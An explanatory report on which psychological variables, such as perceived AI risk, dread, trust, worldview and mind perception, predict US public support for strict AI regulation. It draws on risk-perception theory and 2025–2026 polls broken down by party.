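# What psychological variables predict public support for strict AI regulation

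## What counts as strict regulation, and what it means to predict support for it

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, from making companies test their systems before release to banning some systems. Public-opinion researchers study how much regulation people want. They also try to explain why some people want more than others by looking at their beliefs about AI, whom they trust and their political views.

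Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but they disagree about how strict it should be. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But when asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them only to slow down.

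So the people who favour regulation include some who would halt the industry and some who would let it continue more carefully. Fear of AI alone doesn't explain the difference, because 73% of the same sample were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who wanted to stop. The difference may depend largely on how afraid people are, or on some other variable.

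### From soft to strict

Strict regulation means measures that prohibit or halt some AI development or use, such as a ban on systems smarter than humans. Soft regulation means measures that slow or supervise AI without prohibiting it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction but reserves "softer" for measures without direct enforcement. Mandatory testing is enforced, but it counts as soft here because a company that passes the test can go ahead.

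The vaguest survey questions don't mention a specific policy. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Someone who answers "too little" might want anything from a labelling rule to a worldwide ban.

Questions about testing are more definite. Demand Progress asked, in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) give good examples for slowdowns and bans in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, which describes a 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. For that supplement, 1,099 US adults rated how far they agreed with "I support government regulation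 that slows down AI development" and "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans".

Some measures are hard to classify as soft or strict. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system it found risky. The power to block a system is a form of supervision that becomes a prohibition when an official uses it.

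The wording of a question matters at least as much as its content. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters about several versions of one idea. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists all the questions. In one, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it. Others asked about a temporary ban, under which "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence would be made illegal" until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, because at least two voters in five chose the ban only when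 the alternative was no regulation.

Measured support also depends on whether respondents can back more than one option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found nearly three-quarters of US adults in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have backed both. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick one option, and far fewer chose a strict one.

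A variable that predicts support for one measure need not predict support for another. The 63% will mostly be predicted by variables that make people dislike an unregulated industry, while predicting the 21% requires variables that identify people who still want prohibition when they could have standards. The party gap, for example, varies across the AI Policy Institute questions. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation, but only 5 points more likely to choose standards over no regulation.

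There are also substantive reasons to expect a mismatch. A testing regime needs competent inspectors, so someone who thinks government is useless might see little point in testing but still support a flat ban. When nearly everyone supports a measure, there is little variation in support for any variable to predict.

### The candidate explanations

Most of the candidate predictors are what psychologists call constructs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) explains that a construct is an abstract characteristic that nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure it with specific questions. Two studies can use the same name for a construct but measure it with rather different questions.

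**Perceived AI risk** is a person's judgment of how likely AI is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Bullock and colleagues measured it as average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA, and future generations. Pauketat and colleagues used the same survey to build an "AI Risk" index that also includes the statement that AI safety is among the world's most important issues. That item is closer to salience (how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities), which differs from perceived risk because someone can think AI is dangerous but consider other issues more important.

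General technology risk perception is the tendency to see new technologies of any kind as dangerous. The natural way to measure it is to ask people how dangerous they find several technologies, such as nuclear power and gene editing, and average their answers. It is important to leave AI off the list because the measure would otherwise overlap with perceived AI risk, and researchers couldn't tell whether a person fears AI in particular or new technologies in general.

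Two more possible predictors are beliefs about what AI is. **Perceived agency** is the belief that an AI can plan, choose and act by itself. **Sentience attribution** is the belief that it can feel. The AIMS researchers defined sentience for their respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". They asked how far current language models (systems like ChatGPT) have the capacity to decide their own goals, have their own motivations, seek power, have feelings and experience emotions. They also asked whether ChatGPT is sentient. Pauketat and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. The questions about goals, motivations and power fell into one group and the two about feelings and emotions into another, which is a good reason to treat the two beliefs separately.

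Perceived agency is also distinct from perceived risk. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. A person in the first group can be very afraid of AI and still regard it as a tool.

**Institutional trust** should be split into trust in the government that would write the rules and trust in the companies that would have to obey them. The first might raise support for regulation and the second might lower it. Many people have neither. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for AI regulation in the US and UK, alongside little trust in companies or governments to handle it well alone. For trust in companies, one AIMS question was whether the creators of large language models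 put safety over profits. For trust in government, Bullock and colleagues averaged a direct question about trust with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A person may think the government is able to regulate AI and still not trust it, so the researchers reran their analysis with the trust question alone.

Surveys also measure **political identity** in two ways. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans, independents or something else. Bullock and colleagues used a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Only the second measure distinguishes a moderate Republican from a very conservative one.

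### How to read the numbers

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 people and scores each from 1 to 7 on perceived AI risk, distrust of AI companies, and support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. All figures in this example are invented. The standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average, is 1.5 points on each scale.

A correlation describes how closely two scores follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (a perfect relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect relation in which they rise together). If perceived risk and support for the ban correlate at 0.6, people who are one standard deviation above average in perceived risk are, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average in support. In points, people who score 1.5 higher on risk score 0.9 higher on support, on average. Suppose also that distrust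 correlates at 0.45 with support and at 0.5 with perceived risk.

Distrustful people also tend to see more risk, so part of the association between distrust and support might be due to perceived risk, and vice versa. Researchers usually separate the two with regression, which estimates how the outcome differs with each predictor while the other predictors stay fixed. The result, measured in standard deviations, is called a standardised coefficient. With these three correlations, the coefficient is 0.5 for perceived risk and 0.2 for distrust. If two groups distrust AI companies equally but differ by 1.5 points in perceived risk, their support for the ban will differ by about 0.75 points.

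Variance explained, written R², is the share of the differences between people that the predictors account for. With one predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so perceived risk alone explains 0.36, or 36%, and distrust alone explains about 20%. Together they explain 39% rather than 56% because the two overlap. Predictions for individuals are still imprecise. If the researcher guessed that everybody held the average view, the typical error would be 1.5 points, and knowing both scores for each person reduces it to about 1.2.

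Bullock and colleagues report that support for slowing AI down and support for banning advanced AI correlated at 0.64 in the 2023 AIMS data. Squaring that correlation shows that the two share 41% of their variance. More than half of the variation in support for bans is therefore not shared with support for a slowdown, so it makes sense to look for predictors of each.

The threshold for a large effect size is partly a convention. Bullock and colleagues call a standardised coefficient small below 0.20 and large above 0.50. For correlations, the traditional benchmarks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for small, medium and large, but Pauketat and colleagues cite an analysis of preregistered psychology studies (ones whose researchers fix their plans before seeing the data) that suggests 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41 are more realistic. Prediction is also limited because people's answers change. When the Annenberg Public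 Policy Center asked the same people twice, about four months apart, whether they supported new data centres in their area, their answers correlated at only 0.55. A fixed trait could not explain much more than half of the variation in answers like those.

### Three ways to go wrong

A variable can shift everyone's opinion without predicting who holds which opinion. Between those two Annenberg interviews, opposition to local data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, but hardly moved among the 160 or so independents. The gap between the parties stayed much the same, so party explains almost nothing about why opposition grew. The cause of the growth might not show up in a regression on either set of interviews. If alarming news raised every person's support for the ban in the invented survey by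 exactly one point, every correlation, coefficient and R² would stay the same, because these statistics describe how people differ from one another.

A variable can predict support for strict regulation without causing it. Perceived risk might make people want a ban, but people who already want a ban, perhaps because their friends or their party do, might come to describe AI as dangerous when a pollster asks. A general wariness of technology could also produce both opinions, with neither affecting the other. Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with most statements put to them, since the 2023 survey measured both perceived risk and support for a ban by asking people whether they agreed with statements. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check for this sort of distortion and found the result reassuring, though they accept that the check is not definitive. The direction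 of influence is also unclear for mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to AI. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more of a mind to language models felt less threatened by AI. They say that either attitude might be suppressing the other, and they call for experiments.

How much it matters whether a predictor causes support depends on the purpose. A campaign can use a predictor to decide which people to contact even if it isn't a cause, but a government that hopes to change opinion by changing the predictor needs one that affects support.

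The last mistake is the opposite one, dismissing a real cause because its coefficient is small. Suppose that in the invented survey distrust of companies makes people see more risk, and that seeing more risk makes them want a ban. Perceived risk is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. One standard deviation more distrust raises perceived risk by 0.5. Multiplying that by perceived risk's own effect on support, also 0.5, gives an indirect effect of 0.25. Distrust also has a direct effect of 0.2, so its total effect is 0.45. A regression with both predictors gives only the 0.2 for distrust, because holding perceived risk fixed removes the indirect effect. A reader who compares that 0.2 with the 0.5 for perceived risk and concludes that distrust hardly matters has ignored more than half of its effect. Something similar may explain a result in Bullock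 and colleagues, where trust in AI companies predicted less support for bans only until perceived risk was added to the model.

This is only a possibility, because the same numbers also fit another explanation. If seeing risk makes people distrust the companies, then the missing 0.25 was not an effect of distrust, and its full effect is 0.2. Both explanations produce the same correlations, coefficients and R². To choose between them, a researcher needs evidence about which attitude comes first, or an experiment that changes one attitude in randomly chosen participants and measures the effect on the other.

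## What theories of risk and mind perception lead us to expect

Psychologists were studying fear of technology decades before AI became a political issue. Their theories are useful here because each one predicts which attitude comes first and which others follow from it, an order that a regression on a single survey can't establish. But psychologists developed several of these theories to explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, which is a different question from why one person fears AI more than another.

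### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published the founding study of the psychometric approach, which measures perceived risk with rating scales. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some ranked the 30 by the risk of dying from each, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged benefits in the same way.

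Participants then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with the same instructions, in which participants read that an unacceptable risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice". The question is therefore quite close to one about strict regulation.

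Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether personal skill can prevent harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people think about it calmly or with dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

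Many of the nine ratings were correlated, and a factor analysis reduced them to two dimensions. **Dread risk** is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. Later studies added lack of control and unfairly divided risks and benefits to this dimension. **Unknown risk** is high for hazards that seem new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

The classic case is nuclear power, which scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics in *Rating the Risks*, an early report from the same group. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts put it much lower. Annual deaths from each activity correlated closely with the experts' judgments but only moderately with the lay judgments. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous.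 Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the lay risk judgments almost perfectly.

Slovic concluded in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is, the more they want its risks reduced, and the more they want strict regulation to reduce them.

The link between dread and perceived risk has held up better than the link between perceived risk and the demand for restriction. In 1978, the average perceived risk of an activity correlated at about 0.7 with how much safer people wanted it to be. Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed 75 US adults in 2013 and found much the same order of perceived risk, but the correlation fell to about 0.2, which could easily be chance with only 30 items. Participants rated handguns the riskiest but on average wanted them hardly any safer, while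 they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the link may have faded because people now believe science understands all 30 risks well. If so, it could still hold for AI, because scientists dispute its risks. Averages may also hide a political split over something like handguns, since participants agreed less about how much safer things should be than about how risky they were. The sample was small, so the repeat study doesn't refute Slovic, but it is a good reason to measure support for regulation directly rather than assume it follows from perceived risk.

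Applying these findings to individuals is a bigger problem, because the correlations above compare technologies by their average ratings. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk and found that the nine scales explain 82% of the variance in average perceived risk. Yet Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the approach, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained.

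Both can be right, because averaging a group's ratings removes the disagreements among its members. A model can therefore predict the averages very well but the individuals rather badly. The figures for individuals are more useful for learning who supports an AI ban.

Applied to individuals, the psychometric approach predicts that people who dread AI more than others do will want stricter regulation of it. It also gives a reason to expect general technology risk perception to matter. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), people who find one kind of hazard threatening tend to extend that worry to other kinds. The psychometric explanation is that the hazards share features such as novelty and lack of control. But if AI's own features frighten people, perceived AI risk should still be the better predictor, because a general score also reflects the features of other hazards,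 such as pesticides and power stations.

### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

AI probably scores high on dread, since nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that it could threaten human survival, the most catastrophic outcome a hazard could have. People who fear losing control of AI are also more likely to want stricter regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another to estimate the probability that a person was strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. The probability was 60% for people who found current regulation not strict enough and 29% for people who found it appropriate. Slovic's theory predicts a gap like this, although people's views on regulation could also influence how concerned they are.

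There is less evidence on unknown risk. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* describes AI as very novel and hard to control, but this is an assumption of the study, not something it measured. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring unknown risk. Its respondents rated how predictable AI's consequences are for society and, separately, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk. Researchers can therefore test whether uncertainty about AI matters beyond the belief that it is harmful.

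The best guess, inferred from scattered questions, is that AI belongs near nuclear power on dread and above it on unknown risk. In 2013, nuclear power still scored 5.3 out of 7 for dread and 6.0 for catastrophic potential, but only 2.5 for being unknown to science. Hussain and colleagues included AI among their 1,004 risks and collected ratings on all nine scales, so their data could be used to check this placement directly.

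Giving "AI" a single position may be too simple. Someone might use a chatbot every day without worry and still regard smarter-than-human AI as a potential catastrophe. The theory predicts that this person would support a ban on smarter-than-human AI and be indifferent to chatbots.

The evidence for the unknown dimension is also weak. In the data from Hussain and colleagues, the main dimension resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more variance than the three after it, and some ratings expected to belong to it, such as novelty, were at least as closely related to the first. Sjöberg likewise argues that novelty matters little. It is therefore safer to base predictions about AI on dread.

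Even dread may be less informative than it looks. The original scale asks whether a risk is one that "people have great dread for", so respondents can answer by reporting what other people feel. Those who do feel dread may feel it because they have already concluded that the technology is dangerous, in which case measuring dread is just another way of measuring the perceived risk it was supposed to explain.

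### Why people who see risks see few benefits

People tend to see technologies they find useful as safe, and those they find risky as useless. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes this pattern in research on subjects from gene technology to nuclear energy. Actual risk and benefit should instead rise together across the technologies in use, because people tend to ban or abandon dangerous ones that are useless.

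*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by affect, the good or bad feeling that a person attaches to something. When a question about risk or benefit is hard, people consult that feeling instead of weighing the evidence. Someone who likes nuclear power will call it both useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it will call it neither.

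A less emotional explanation is that people asked about risk may subtract the benefits first and report what is left. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate 23 items, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per item. Hurried people have less time to subtract and more reason to rely on feeling. For a typical item, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.12 among students who took their time and −0.37 among those who had to hurry. For alcohol, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. These stronger negative correlations under time pressure favour feeling over subtraction, but the difference was only borderline when the correlations were calculated within each student's own ratings.

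Their second experiment tested whether changing how people judged a technology's risks would also change how they judged its benefits, and vice versa. In it, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of three technologies. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average perceived risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised its average perceived benefit from 5.3 to 6.0, even though the text didn't discuss benefits.

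The texts moved the judgment they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%. Emir Efendić and colleagues still replicated the overall pattern in two larger studies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021). Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, found no relation between average judgments of risk and benefit across 30 activities. Different participants made the two judgments in that study, so no one person's feelings could have influenced both.

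If the theory is right about AI, an overall like or dislike of AI shapes both perceived risk and support for regulation. Perceived benefit should then predict opposition to a ban about as well as perceived risk predicts support for one, and both should predict less once researchers control for the overall feeling. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked people in Germany to judge possible future developments in AI, offers a hint of this. Perceived benefit had a coefficient of 0.71 in predicting how much they valued a development, and perceived risk had one of −0.50. Researchers who measure only perceived risk may therefore mistake the effect of a general attitude to AI for an effect of perceived risk.

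The theory should also predict support for strict regulation better than support for soft regulation. Someone who loves cars can still want compulsory brake tests, but is less likely to want cars banned.

### Trust where knowledge runs out

Most people can't judge whether an AI company's safety tests are any good, but they can rely on whoever is in charge. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) expected people to do this only when they lack knowledge. They asked 91 participants how risky and beneficial 25 hazardous technologies and activities were, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities that manage it. Trust was strongly correlated with judged risk and benefit for hazards that participants knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for familiar hazards.

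Trust also explained part of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which weakened when the researchers controlled for trust. People's apparent feelings about a technology may therefore partly reflect how they feel about the people who run it.

For AI, this predicts that distrust of companies raises perceived risk, which in turn raises support for strict regulation. The effect should be largest among people who know least about AI. The kind of knowledge matters, because people who use a chatbot every day learn how often it makes mistakes, but not whether a future system could escape human control. As people gain experience, trust might therefore lose its influence on their opinions about everyday uses of AI but still influence their opinions about a ban on smarter-than-human systems, which nobody has experienced.

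The effect of trust in government is harder to predict. People who trust that government is already managing AI well should see less risk and less need for new rules. But trust should also make new rules more attractive to people who expect government to enforce them. The two effects could cancel out, and a survey would then show no relation between trust and support for regulation, even though trust mattered to nearly everyone.

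In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of this literature, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that researchers have often questioned whether trust is important at all, and argues that the form of trust matters too. Someone might think an AI company is honest but incompetent, or competent but reckless. A single question about "trust" can't distinguish these views, or distinguish trust in companies from trust in AI systems, which Bullock and colleagues treat as a separate predictor.

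### Worldviews and political identity

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and several colleagues developed **cultural cognition**, the theory that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. An ordinary voter's opinion of nuclear power makes no difference to nuclear policy, but it can damage the voter's standing among friends who disagree.

Kahan's group measures values on two scales. The scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism measures whether people think authority and resources should follow social rank. The scale from individualism to communitarianism measures whether they think people should fend for themselves or society should look after them. Individualists tend to value free markets, so they have a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, since danger would justify restricting it. Egalitarians and communitarians tend to be more suspicious of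 commerce and have a motive to believe that an industry is dangerous.

Their best-known test on a new technology was a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most of the American participants knew little about. Among those who got no information about it, opinions hardly differed by worldview. Among those who read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits, hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so.

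Kahan and colleagues expect people to use what they know to defend their political side, so the political gap over AI regulation should be widest among the best informed. This conflicts with the trust theory of Siegrist and Cvetkovich, who expect people to rely less on trust as a shortcut when they know more.

It's less clear which side should want stricter rules. The argument about commerce suggests that the left should, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, found that conservative Americans were more averse to AI. Either side could have a reason to fear AI, since it could threaten established authority and traditional jobs as easily as it could enrich a few companies. This is a weakness in the theory, because it can fit whichever side turns out to be more worried. Only its prediction that informed people will divide is easy to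 test.

Sjöberg objects that cultural worldviews accounted for only about 5 to 10% of the variance in perceived risk in the surveys he analysed. If that holds for AI, a person's worldview only weakly predicts how dangerous they think AI is.

Kahan answered critics of this kind in a 2012 essay, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. He argued in part that earlier researchers measured worldviews with unreliable scales, which makes any relation between worldviews and other variables look weaker than it is. He also treated feelings and trust as mediators between worldviews and perceived risk, so on his account worldview and dread aren't competing explanations.

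A variable that explains a small share of variance can also matter a lot in politics. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, the parties differed by 17 points. If the two parties are equally large and about 63% of people prefer the ban overall, party explains only about 3% of the variance in that choice, but a 17-point gap can easily decide how a legislator votes.

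Worldviews could be important causes of support for strict AI regulation even if they predict it weakly, because they may work by shaping other attitudes. To guess whether a particular person supports a ban, it would still be better to ask how dangerous they think AI is. The claim that worldviews work through other attitudes also needs evidence, since someone could defend any weak predictor in the same way.

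### Agency, experience and two kinds of moral concern

The theories so far treat AI as one more hazard, but AI, unlike pesticides, can seem to have a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied how people attribute minds. In an online survey, more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, an adult, God and a robot called Kismet. For each pair, they judged which character was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans.

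The survey covered 18 capacities, which fell into two groups. Eleven were forms of experience, such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and seven were forms of agency, such as self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated adults high on both. They saw the baby as having plenty of experience but little agency, God as having plenty of agency but little experience, and the robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

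Participants also said which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which they would find it more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People hold agents responsible for what they do and feel concern for beings that can suffer. As in the early risk studies, these correlations are across characters, not respondents, so they don't show that a person who sees more agency in AI than others do will also blame it more.

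Perceived agency should also affect fear, which the study didn't measure. Something that can make plans can plan to do harm, and it can resist attempts to stop it. Perceiving agency in AI should therefore make it seem uncontrollable, which should increase dread and, in turn, support for strict regulation. But a person who blames the AI itself for an accident might put less blame on the company that built it, and so see less reason to regulate the company.

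**Sentience attribution** could raise or lower support for strict regulation, depending on the policy. Someone who thinks AI can suffer may support a ban on developing it, for the AI's own sake, but object to shutting down or deleting existing systems, and so oppose a law that requires dangerous ones to be switched off. A survey that combines support for both policies into one score could miss both effects.

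A machine that feels may also make people uneasy, whether or not they are concerned for it. Gray and Wegner later reported that people found such machines more unnerving than machines that only act, which is relevant to the experiments with AI described as sentient or autonomous. Unease would give people a reason to support restrictions even if they had no sympathy for the AI. To distinguish unease from concern, researchers need to ask about protecting AI as well as about banning it.

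### Rival predictions

Almost all of these theories include perceived risk, usually as the last step before support for regulation. Finding that it is the strongest predictor would not be enough to show that the psychometric approach is right, because feelings, distrust, worldviews or perceived agency may have led people to perceive the risk. Researchers can test these theories better by holding one attitude fixed, comparing informed and uninformed people, or changing an attitude experimentally.

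| Theory | What should predict support for strict regulation best | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric approach | Perceived AI risk, especially dread of uncontrollable and catastrophic harm | General technology risk perception predicts support better, or people who dread AI are no keener on bans than others |
| Affect heuristic | Overall liking or disliking of AI, with perceived risk and benefit about equally strong in opposite directions | Perceived risk predicts just as well with overall feeling held fixed, or information about benefits leaves perceived risk unchanged |
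| Trust as a substitute for knowledge | Distrust of AI companies, mainly among people who know little about AI | Distrust matters just as much among the well informed, or has no relation to perceived risk |
| Cultural cognition | Worldview or political identity, with the widest gap among the best informed | Identity predicts little even before perceived risk enters the model, or informed people on opposite sides agree more than uninformed ones |
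| Mind perception: agency | Perceived agency, acting through fear | People who see AI as an agent are no more afraid of it, or changing perceived agency leaves support unchanged |
| Mind perception: experience | Sentience attribution, with the direction depending on whether a measure prevents sentient AI or harms it | Sentience attribution is unrelated both to support for bans and to support for protecting AI |

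## Opinion polls: how support differs by party and how that has changed

Cultural cognition theory predicts that political identity will divide people over AI, but not which side will want stricter rules. In most US polls from 2025 and 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want AI regulated, though most Republicans wanted it too. The gap ranged from zero to more than 20 points depending on the question, and on a few questions Republicans were more supportive.

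### The size of the gap

The broadest questions are about whether government is doing enough. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed by the University of Southern California (USC) in October 2026 answered "too little", including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 72% of independents and others. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which used almost the same question, only 65% of 1,330 US citizens said "too little" in February and March 2026, and the parties were further apart.

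Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI or the purpose of regulation. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

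*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a 2025 university poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, asked whether government should "strictly" regulate AI. Respondents could take that to mean tough inspections as easily as a ban. In another 2025 university poll, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 1,202 adults read a briefing and arguments on both sides before judging each proposal.

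The table runs from the largest Democratic lead to the largest Republican one.

| Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar 2026 | 65% | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow (AP-NORC), Sept 2026 | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government is doing too little to regulate AI | Millman (USC), Oct 2026 | 76% | 86% | 68% | 18 |
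| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | 66% | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, Apr 2025 | 58% | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Protecting the public before promoting innovation | Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | 80% | 83% | 77% | 6 |
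| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 86% | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 71% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | Program for Public Consultation, July–Aug 2025 | 79% | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Federal testing of advanced models for national security risks | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 59% | 56% | 65% | −9 |

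Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample, which means the margin for a difference between the two parties is up to 10 points. Only the gap on the ban, out of its four in the table, is clearly real. But other pollsters have also found that Republicans support regulation as much as Democrats or slightly more. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

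Even with the largest gap in the table, party explains only about 6% of the variance in Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) polled 2,257 likely voters and found that Democrats and Republicans agreed more about regulating AI than about regulating business in general. When asked what worried them more about regulating AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer. On a similar question about business in general, 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans chose one answer, while 27% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose the other. Most Republicans seem to treat AI as an exception to their usual view of regulation, at least for now.

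### Where the parties agree and where they divide

The parties agree most about specific safeguards, including tests and off switches. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans also said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people in both parties share these two priorities. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment.

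Most Republicans and most Democrats support some strict measures, including bans. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats would make it illegal for political campaigns to use deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of people or events) in their advertisements. In addition, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the US to work towards a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire by themselves.

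The parties do differ over bans that would stop companies from building AI systems or data centres. Besides the 17-point gap on banning more powerful systems, the AI Policy Institute found a 15-point gap on data centres. Asked to choose between keeping new data centres out of their community and allowing them with guardrails on the AI itself, 44% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans chose to keep them out. This fits the parties' different priorities because, unlike a ban on deepfake adverts, a halt to building threatens growth and the US position in the race with China. Data centres also raise environmental objections that have little to do with AI, so the data centre gap may overstate the parties' disagreement about AI. Still, party probably predicts support for halting AI development better than it predicts support for banning particular uses.

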